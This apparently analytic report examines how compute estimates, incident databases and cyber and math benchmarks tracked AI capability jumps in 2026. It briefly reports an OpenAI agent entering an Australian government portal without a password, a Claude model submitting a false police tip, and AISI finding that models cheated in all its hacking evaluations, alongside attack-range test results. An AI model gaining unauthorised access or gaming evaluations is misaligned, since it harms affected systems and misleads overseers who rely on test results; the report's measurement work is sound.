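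*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six ways of predicting how well models do as agents, using inputs such as compute or release date. The forecasts in Apollo Research's summary of the same title use a model's release date to predict its Chatbot Arena rating, then use that rating to predict its benchmark score. This method doesn't need compute estimates, but it extends the existing trend and so can't predict a departure from it.

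Nesov also expects a large Anthropic training run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. His earlier figure for a 2027 frontier model was again four times higher, at 6 × 10²⁷, though in 8-bit format. Checking the forecast will probably require Anthropic to publish the number of operations.

### How capability can rise while compute stays flat

Even an exact compute figure would not reveal how capable a model is. Ho and colleagues describe the connection with this equation:

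*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

*C* is capability on the scale behind the ECI, *F* is training compute, and log is the natural logarithm. The slope *k* is how much capability rises with log compute, and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average slope was 0.168, so doubling compute adds about 0.12 units of capability.

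They then calculated *b* for frontier models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Raising *b* by that much has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so each year developers needed only about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. On these figures, better algorithms and data produced slightly more than half of the rise, and a 4.5-fold annual increase in compute would account for the rest. The table shows what happens if compute stops growing but algorithms keep improving at the same rate.

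| Years from now | Capability gain, compute growing 4.5-fold a year | Capability gain, compute flat | Compute needed to match a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.59 | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.65 | 0.89 | 1 × 10²⁴ |

If compute stayed flat, frontier models would still improve as much as they did from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in about three and a half years, compared with just under two if compute kept growing. A tracker that measured only the size of training runs would show none of this improvement under flat compute.

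The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The estimated yearly gain is 5 and 4 times for the first two Llama generations but 20 times for Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. With compute held fixed, capability could rise by anything from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. Compute would be a good guide to the frontier's progress near the bottom of that range but almost useless near the top.

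Smaller experiments give a much lower rate of efficiency gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations, using public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency grew about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

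Part of the difference may come from methods that help more in larger runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues' equation assumes the same gain at every scale. Patel and Han also studied only pretraining, so their estimate leaves out the later training that produced reasoning models.

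By the equation, an error of a factor of 30 in a compute estimate corresponds to 0.57 units of capability, or about a year of frontier progress. The equation also suggests that compute did not cause the acceleration of 2024. To raise the frontier's pace from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year through compute alone, developers would have had to multiply compute's annual growth factor by about 7, for example from 4.5 to 33. Chipmakers could hardly have supplied that much compute, and anyone tracking chips would have noticed. Compute data can therefore help explain an acceleration afterwards by ruling out one cause, even when they gave no warning of it.

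### Anthropic's disclosure

Outsiders can rarely check their compute estimates, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

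Nesov's earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 series was therefore probably at least three times too high. His revision by a factor of four corresponds to 0.23 units of capability, or five months of frontier progress. That error is modest for this field, but large enough to hide or create an apparent jump in efficiency. This is only one person's guess, and Epoch AI has too few estimates for recent frontier models to allow a broader comparison.

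Kaplan gave a limit for most models, not a figure for each. Nesov points out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Kaplan also published data on models that improved greatly with little change in pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. This gain of 10 points in eight months equals the frontier's recent pace of about 15 points a year. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, so total training compute may have risen, but someone who estimated only pretraining compute could easily have missed the improvement.

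OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 on the AECI, while o3 scored 149. Anthropic used different test settings for different models, but Epoch AI's public index shows nearly the same gap, 137 to 147.

These disclosures led backslashN to worry about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a developer might build a dangerous model on a cluster too small to be noticed. Nesov replied that a model of a given strength still requires a minimum amount of compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, an equally strong model would still take 10²⁶ operations. Compute data could then show which developers cannot yet build such a model, although the minimum falls as algorithms improve.

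### Compute spent on running models

Training compute does not include the computing power a model uses when it works on a task. Many models do better if they can reason for longer, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, and this uses more compute without changing the model.

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks that test-time scaling has probably sped up AI progress, and argues that some recent models keep improving when they get far more compute per task than they used in training. Better management of long contexts and teams of cooperating agents could extend the effect. If he is right, a customer with a large budget could produce a capability jump months after a model's release, and testers with smaller budgets would miss it.

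Chip counts only partly capture growth in the capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### How a company divides its chips

A company can also speed up its research without buying chips by reassigning some that serve customers. The 10²⁶ limit in Kaplan's statement applies to training individual models and doesn't include all the experiments that led to them.

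Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how this affects progress:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor here includes work by both people and AI. If labor stays the same, doubling research compute makes software progress about 37% faster. Tadepalli stresses that his main conclusion doesn't depend on this exact equation.

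*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its compute for research on new capabilities and 19% for serving customers. In the paper's slower alternative, capabilities research gets 19% and serving customers gets 51%. By Tadepalli's equation, a company that switched from the slower division to the faster one would make software progress 73% faster, but the switch would not show up in satellite images or chip sales.

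Only the company can supply the missing figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how compute is divided as one of three things the public should be able to follow, and provides a snapshot of that division from inside the company. Outsiders would need several such snapshots to notice a shift toward research. Larsen and Dean propose that all AI companies publish these figures regularly and that independent auditors check them.

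## What incident databases can and cannot reveal

Incident reports come after people have started using a model, whereas chip orders and building permits come before it exists. The reports could show what benchmarks miss, including abilities that the developer overlooked. But the number of reports depends so heavily on who is looking for incidents, and when, that it is a poor guide to how fast capability is changing.

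### How an event becomes an entry

Before an event appears in an incident database, someone has to notice it, connect it to an AI system and make it public. An editor or a program then has to find the report, decide whether it qualifies and combine it with other reports of the same event. An event can drop out at any of these steps.

The databases differ on whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain that their editors include "near harm", such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Under the OECD's definitions, a near miss like that is a hazard rather than an incident.

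It can also be unclear how many incidents to count. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. That could count as one incident or as one for every family, and nobody knows exactly when it began. A chatbot error that affects thousands of users raises the same problem. So a system could do far more damage than its predecessor without adding many entries to a database.

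### Three trackers and their counts

The AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. Its editors added 148 entries from May to July, compared with 108 from November to January (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Coverage has been uneven from the start. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* says that, for the original collection, a research assistant followed promising links from the first three pages of Google results, and it describes the contents as "public incidents", not as all known ones.

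The OECD's automated monitor is much larger. A news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, and the software checks the roughly 1,000 that relate to AI. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards on 10 November 2026, up from 17,629 in mid-September, or 23 more per day. (The OECD's description of its method gives two different averages, about 10 a day and about 30.)

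Many of these entries have little to do with what AI systems did. The hazards listed for 10 November include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data center parts and a German official's forecast of job losses over 15 years. A count of such entries partly measures how much journalists write about AI policy.

The OECD also changed its method in November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports that 89% of the incidents flagged by the older software were real, but the test set had 245 incidents and only 94 other examples. Real news contains a much larger share of non-incidents, so the share of false alarms could have been much higher in use. The OECD is relabeling older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, a change in the trend around late 2024, just when reasoning models arrived, could come from the change in method.

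According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. Because the tracker doesn't collect its own incidents, it has the same gaps as the database, and its staff warn that its trends are only indicative.

Severity is especially hard to judge. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated 10 incidents, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings from several language models agreed with the experts' final, negotiated ratings at least as well as the experts' independent ratings had agreed with each other. That is a fairly low bar, and the sample of 10 incidents is tiny.

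### Why a count rises

The number of entries depends on four things:

entries = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms reported × share of reports entered

More use raises the first term, more press attention raises the third, and easier reporting mainly raises the fourth. A more capable model may cause more or fewer harms per use, because it makes fewer mistakes but is more useful to criminals. It also attracts more users. A capability jump could therefore raise the count, lower it or leave it unchanged.

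Entries rose 37%, from 108 to 148, and a rise of only 8% in each of the four terms would produce that increase. Editors' choices also explain some of it. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed manipulated videos around an election there and then worked backward through the local press. Those 15 equal more than a third of the increase, although the earlier batch may have had clusters of its own.

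An incident rate would be more informative than a count. If recorded AI fraud rose from 100 cases a year to 180 while the number of users rose from 500 million to 900 million, the rate per user would not have changed. Incidents per task would be a better measure still, since one person may ask a chatbot one question a week while another runs agents all day. To calculate it, researchers would need AI companies to report how many tasks of each kind people run, by model and month. They would also need a fixed definition of an incident and some way to estimate how many incidents go unreported.

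Researchers can estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two databases. If one database has 100 incidents, another has 200, and 20 appear in both, the second database caught 20% of the first one's incidents. If it catches the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 1,000. But databases that both rely on the press tend to miss the same events, so the estimate would be too low.

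The OECD already publishes a simpler rate, which is the percentage of all AI events in the news that are incidents or hazards. That percentage has fallen, even though incidents seem to be getting more attention. It corrects for the growth of AI news, but it would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI stocks while the number of harms stayed the same.

### Whether a count has ever signaled a jump

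There seems to be no public case in which a rising incident count gave the first sign of a capability jump. The closest candidate is the rise in the AI Incident Database from fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 to 362 in 2025, according to Globaia, which credits Stanford's AI Index. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. These generators had improved, but anyone could see that by trying one, and the count showed only later that people were using them to cause harm.

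The yearly incident totals do not show the acceleration of 2024. Time reported that incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October. These figures are consistent with the same steady growth continuing.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. This share can fall without any improvement in the models if other kinds of incidents increase. For example, if 60 of 100 incidents are malfunctions one year, and the next year has 60 malfunctions and 140 other incidents, mostly scams, the share falls from 60% to 30%.

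A narrower category could work better. Atherton put 11 of the 148 entries under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, where a jump in autonomous hacking should show up. If 11 per quarter is normal and an analyst raises an alarm at 18 or more, chance alone would trigger the alarm in about 3% of quarters. If such events doubled, and editors entered two thirds of the additional ones in the same quarter, the count would average about 18 and the analyst would notice slightly more than half the time. That is decent for such a small sample, but it assumes that editors keep searching as they do now. The alarm would also show only that incidents had increased, which could happen just because more people were using agents.

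A single incident can reveal more than a count of incidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into an Australian government portal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that the model had found a way to make the server run its instructions through a public reporting page, without a password. One well-documented case like this proves that a model could do something at a certain date, but not that earlier models couldn't.

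### How long incidents take to appear

The AI Incident Database publishes the date of each event, so it's possible to check how old its new entries are. Among the first 122 entries added from May to July 2026, 119 have a date:

| When the event happened | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 41 | 34% |
| January to April 2026 | 31 | 26% |
| Before 2026 | 47 | 39% |

The median event happened on 15 March, so entries typically appeared about three months after the event. Some of the older cases come from deliberate searches of the archives, and this is only one batch.

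If this pattern is typical and the number of incidents is steady, the first count for any quarter includes only about a third of the incidents editors will eventually record for it. Past totals therefore keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns. An analyst looking for an acceleration should compare counts of the same age, such as each quarter's total six months after the quarter ended.

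The AI Incident Database has a page on reporting lag, which *Apps and Summaries* defines as the time between an incident and the first published report. This leaves out the time editors take to add it to the database.

For incidents inside AI companies, the public may wait months even for that first report:

| Event in 2026 | Date | Agency notified | Public | Days until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
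| OpenAI agent enters an Australian government portal | 18 June | 10 September | by 24 September | at most 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police site | 18 July | 7 October | 9 October | 83 |

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and that nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only from Anthropic. The tip had been in those records since July, but nothing there linked it to an AI company.

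The incident also shows why the date of an event is weak evidence of when a capability appeared. Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's smaller models and had been out since 2025, and filling in a web form was not a new ability. The incident depended on Anthropic having let the model act on live websites.

OpenAI found the Australian breach in mid-August, about 58 days after it happened, during a review of earlier training and testing. It then took almost four weeks to email the agency, at a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

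The database's roundup for May to July did not include the summer's most informative agent incidents. Atherton published it on 11 August, weeks before anyone outside the two companies could have reported them.

News dates can also be misleading. The OECD's monitor labeled a 10 November entry about Australia's plan for an AI regulator as an incident because the article mentioned the June breach. Someone counting incidents by date would place the breach 145 days too late. They might also count it twice, because the OECD's software usually treats articles published more than four days after an event as a separate event.

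### Vulnerability and bug-fix counts

Counts of software flaws could respond to a capability jump faster than counts of AI incidents, because a flaw can be reported before it harms anyone. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which inspired the AI Incident Database, gives each reported flaw a standard identifier. If AI made flaws much easier to find, the number of new identifiers should rise soon afterwards.

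A rise in reported software flaws would be hard to convert into a measure of AI capability, because the number found also depends on how many people are looking and how much computing power they use. AI tools make reports easier to write. Programmers may be producing more code, some of it written by AI, and so more flaws. A company that works through a backlog of old reports can raise the count without finding anything new.

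An analyst could check whether a surge in reports is mostly trivial ones by looking at the share of reported flaws that attackers exploit. A surge of trivial reports should lower that share, whereas a steady share would mean that exploited flaws had increased as fast as the total. But attackers might also have become better at exploiting flaws, so a steady share wouldn't show how much better AI had become at finding them.

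Security fixes in a single product, such as the Firefox browser, would be easier to interpret because the software and the team stay roughly the same. A sharp rise in fixes in the first releases after Firefox's developers began using Claude Mythos Preview, with the model listed in the credits, would be good evidence that the model could find flaws earlier methods had missed. But the developers might also have searched harder, or put off other work to fix security bugs. Running an older model on the same code with the same budget would help separate these explanations.

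Even so, these counts lag because researchers usually give developers time to fix a flaw before publishing it, often around 90 days. A jump in April might not be fully visible until July. The count could also fall once the easier flaws are gone, even as models continue to improve. Controlled tests of hacking ability avoid some of these problems.

### What companies have to report

Companies have a reason to keep incidents to themselves. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) points out that plaintiffs' lawyers could obtain a company's written record of harms and use it in court. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) finds that voluntary reporting left gaps in American healthcare data, and recommends combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and submissions from the public.

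Some laws now require reports from developers of the most capable models:

| Law | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under its code of practice, depending on the harm | No general duty to publish individual reports |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027 |
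| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Annual reports from a new state office |

McGregor notes that the European and Californian rules apply only to the most serious incidents, and that the systems for collecting and sharing incident data at scale don't exist yet. California's SB 53 mainly concerns deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. The false tip in Philadelphia almost certainly would not qualify.

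The deadlines also start too late, because most of the delay in the Australian case came before OpenAI knew about the breach. Under a 15-day rule counted from when it discovered the breach in mid-August, OpenAI's notice would have been due around 30 August, only 11 days before it wrote. Requiring companies to monitor their agents would probably save more time than a shorter deadline.

Further reporting rules, if they take effect, would probably increase the number of known incidents even if AI systems behaved exactly as before. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define types of incident and create a path to federal reporting. Australia's planned regulator would require rapid incident reports and could impose penalties. Trackers would need to keep mandatory reports in a separate series, or a rise caused by a new law could look like a capability jump.

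## What trackers showed of the 2026 jumps in hacking and mathematics

In 2026, AI models became much better at breaking into computer networks and at solving open problems in mathematics. Outsiders were already testing models in both fields, so we can compare their results with what the models then did.

### Claude Mythos Preview, from February to June

Anthropic's staff saw early signs of very strong general abilities while they were still training Mythos Preview, according to the technical report released with the model. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behavior before allowing wide internal use, which began on 24 February. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave access only to a few partners for defensive work because of the model's hacking skills.

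The first detailed independent results followed within about two weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The conditions were easy in some ways, because the model started with access to the network, nobody defended it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

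Mythos Preview finished only three times, but six earlier models never finished in 40 attempts with the same budget of 100 million tokens. If all seven models had been equally good, the chance that all three successes would be Mythos Preview's is about 0.6%. The result was therefore strong evidence of an improvement, though not of its size.

AISI could report so quickly because it had already built the network and published results for seven other models. Running the test is cheap. According to The Decoder, one attempt with the full budget cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

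| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could have known |
|---|---|---|
| February | AISI estimates that hacking time horizons double every 4.7 months | AISI |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model | The public, from the developer |
| April | AISI reports that it finished The Last Ones | The public, from an independent test |
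| 30 April | AISI reports similar results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The public |
| May | AISI publishes its trend and better results for a newer version of Mythos Preview | The public |
| 11 June | Epoch AI estimates the size of the jump | The public |

Mythos Preview far exceeded AISI's trend for hacking. AISI calculates time horizons for hacking as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, which had a horizon of 16 minutes. If that model was on the trend line, a doubling every 4.7 months would have put the frontier at about 40 minutes in early April 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks that take people eight hours or more, every time.

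An eight-hour horizon would be about 17 months ahead of the trend, but that figure depends on only six tasks, and AISI had human completion times for just a few of them. AISI's task suite had reached its limit, as METR's did when METR could estimate only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours.

#### Why the size took longer to establish

Three weeks after the announcement, Mythos' lead seemed to have vanished. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, a figure AISI later put at 3. *How good is Mythos?*, a skeptical analysis, called the two models tied on all of AISI's tests but noted that the uncertainty was very wide. That was a fair reading of the results available then.

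AISI had tested an early version of the model. A newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The result on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence because no model had finished that network before.

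In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. The index put the April version of Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval, 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Several older benchmarks were too close to saturation to distinguish the two models, but newer, harder ones could.

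The company's own claim became public 42 days after internal use began, and this independent estimate became public 107 days after internal use began.

Most of the benchmarks in the index measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was better at discovering flaws. Partners reported far more flaws after April, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits to look for them. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

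### Level jump or acceleration?

Anthropic's own index, the AECI, showed a jump in general capability too. A straight line through the company's best models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it:

5.8 / 13.6 × 12 = 5.1 months

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days later. By Anthropic's figures, it was 1.0 point above the same line, which is within the normal error.

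| Measure | Model | Months ahead of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, general capability | Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1 |
| AECI, general capability | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 7 (3 to 13) |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | GPT-5.5 | 3 (1 to 5) |

Anthropic also fitted two joined lines to its scores, using the method of Ho and colleagues, and found that the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where it put the breakpoint. A one-time jump in scores would give much the same result as a lasting acceleration. If the trend stayed at 13.6 points a year and one model, released two months after the last, scored 5.8 points above that trend, a line between those two models would rise by about 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old pace. Only scores from later models can distinguish the two explanations,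 and Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

Later public scores fit a one-time jump better than a lasting acceleration. If the general frontier had moved at 1.86 times its usual 15 points a year since April, it would have been about 5 points above the old trend by September, or about 20 points above at 4.3 times the usual rate. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line. Epoch's and Anthropic's indices use different benchmarks, so this does not directly test Anthropic's result, but a lasting general acceleration of that size should have been visible on both.

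#### Three explanations for the jump

One explanation is that Mythos Preview is a larger model. It belongs to a tier above Opus and is widely thought to be bigger, although Anthropic hasn't published its size. This fits the result for Opus 4.7, because a gain from size would not carry over to a smaller model released the following week. The gain would also happen only once unless Anthropic kept making its models larger.

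Anthropic's choice of benchmarks may also account for some of the general jump in the AECI score. The AECI draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and Anthropic calls their selection its greatest uncertainty. Few were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and the size of the bend varied a lot when the company changed its data and methods. Todd, who writes about AI on Substack, relayed a report that Epoch AI had released no official overall score for the model and that outsiders believed the model was on trend. The choice of benchmarks can't explain the jump in hacking, which AISI and Epoch AI both found.

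A third possibility is that research sped up, perhaps because AI was already helping to build AI. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributes the gains it can identify to human researchers who had little help from AI. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish. Opus 4.7 is weak evidence either way, because it came out too soon to benefit much from any work that Mythos Preview had sped up.

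These explanations can all be partly true. A larger model seems the most likely main cause, since it explains both the jump and the return to trend.

General progress alone may explain the jump in hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in areas like programming and autonomy. The AECI figure of 5.1 months is well within Epoch AI's interval for hacking, as one would expect if AISI is right.

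### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

General capability may have returned to its trend, but hacking ability kept improving quickly. AISI spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes it as a company network with no intentionally planted way in, unlike all the earlier networks.

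On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of runs and their times and costs.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
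| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could do with the models. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

Zero Energy was saturated the first time AISI used it on these models. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%, but they can't show how much harder a network the model could have handled. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test to last a lot longer, so its own experts had underestimated the pace even after the surprise in April. The falling cost is more informative, since GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job for 61% less money than its predecessor.

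Some public signs had appeared earlier. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the company's level for models that can attack well-protected systems without human help. The security company Irregular also tested the model, and its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* described large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierCyber, a test that uses real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, so the test can still show another jump.

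Independent confirmation came late for GPT-6 Astra, with AISI publishing its report 83 days after Artificial Analysis had scored the model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November and published 18 days later, about two weeks after the launch.

#### Hacking on a single scale

Each of these networks is a different test, so it is hard to tell from them whether progress in hacking has permanently accelerated. CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's tests, covers most of the period. A model gets credit only if it completes a whole attack scenario.

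| Model | Released | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 (limited) | 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 59% |

Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers are comparable. The best score rose by about 30 points in the five months before Mythos Preview's release in April and by another 30 in the five months after it. If the April release had been a one-time jump, progress should have slowed afterwards. The pattern looks more like a lasting acceleration, but the data cover only four models, Gemini 3 Pro may not have been the best hacker of its time, and a model can improve while still scoring 0%.

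AISI wrote in May that it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun. By December, NCSC had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The title shows that the agency took the change seriously, but "step change" could mean a jump in level rather than a faster trend.

Cheating and limits on computing power affect all of AISI's results. AISI reported on its blog in July that models had cheated in all its hacking evaluations. It also reported that raising the limit on a model's computing power changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. A fixed limit keeps comparisons fair but, like a fixed scaffold, can hide progress.

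### FrontierMath and the open problems

The main public warning in mathematics came from FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

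A rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months doesn't by itself show that progress sped up. Under the ECI's formula, the rise corresponds to a capability gain of 6.65 divided by the benchmark's slope. If the slope is 4, the gain is 1.66 units, or 29 months of progress at the pace since 2024. If the slope is about 8, the gain is 0.8 units, which is what that pace would have produced in 14 months. The revision of the problems also makes the comparison less precise.

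In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight trend shapes for a measure built from several math benchmarks and found strong signs that progress had accelerated since 2024. A month later, AI solved a famous open math problem for the first time.

| Date | Benchmarks | Research results |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best Tier 4 score is about 5% | |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI reports an acceleration in math | |
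| May 2026 | | Unit distance conjecture disproved |
| July 2026 | | Jacobian conjecture known to be false |
| September 2026 | Tier 4 saturated at 97.6% | |
| October 2026 | | Unique Games Conjecture proved |
| November 2026 | | Riemann hypothesis proved |
| December 2026 | | Invariant subspace problem and smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture settled |

The unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved it and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was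 extremely quick to check.

The larger results came after Tier 4 was saturated. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well computers can approximate the answers to many optimization problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses that proof and a second OpenAI result, that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Matemáticas y sus fronteras and GeekRadar reported that in the first days of December, Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem and an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

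The benchmarks moved only slightly earlier than the results. Epoch AI's report came about a month before the first result, and Tier 4 was saturated about a month before the October proofs. From September, the tier could no longer show improvement, though the most important results were still to come.

OpenAI's internal models produced several of these results, and trackers that score only released models could not have included them. But anyone with the right skills can check a proof without access to the model, so outsiders could confirm the results quickly. They had to wait for access to confirm a jump in hacking.

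#### Thirty-two problems in six months

In early December, the LessWrong user djbinder published *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

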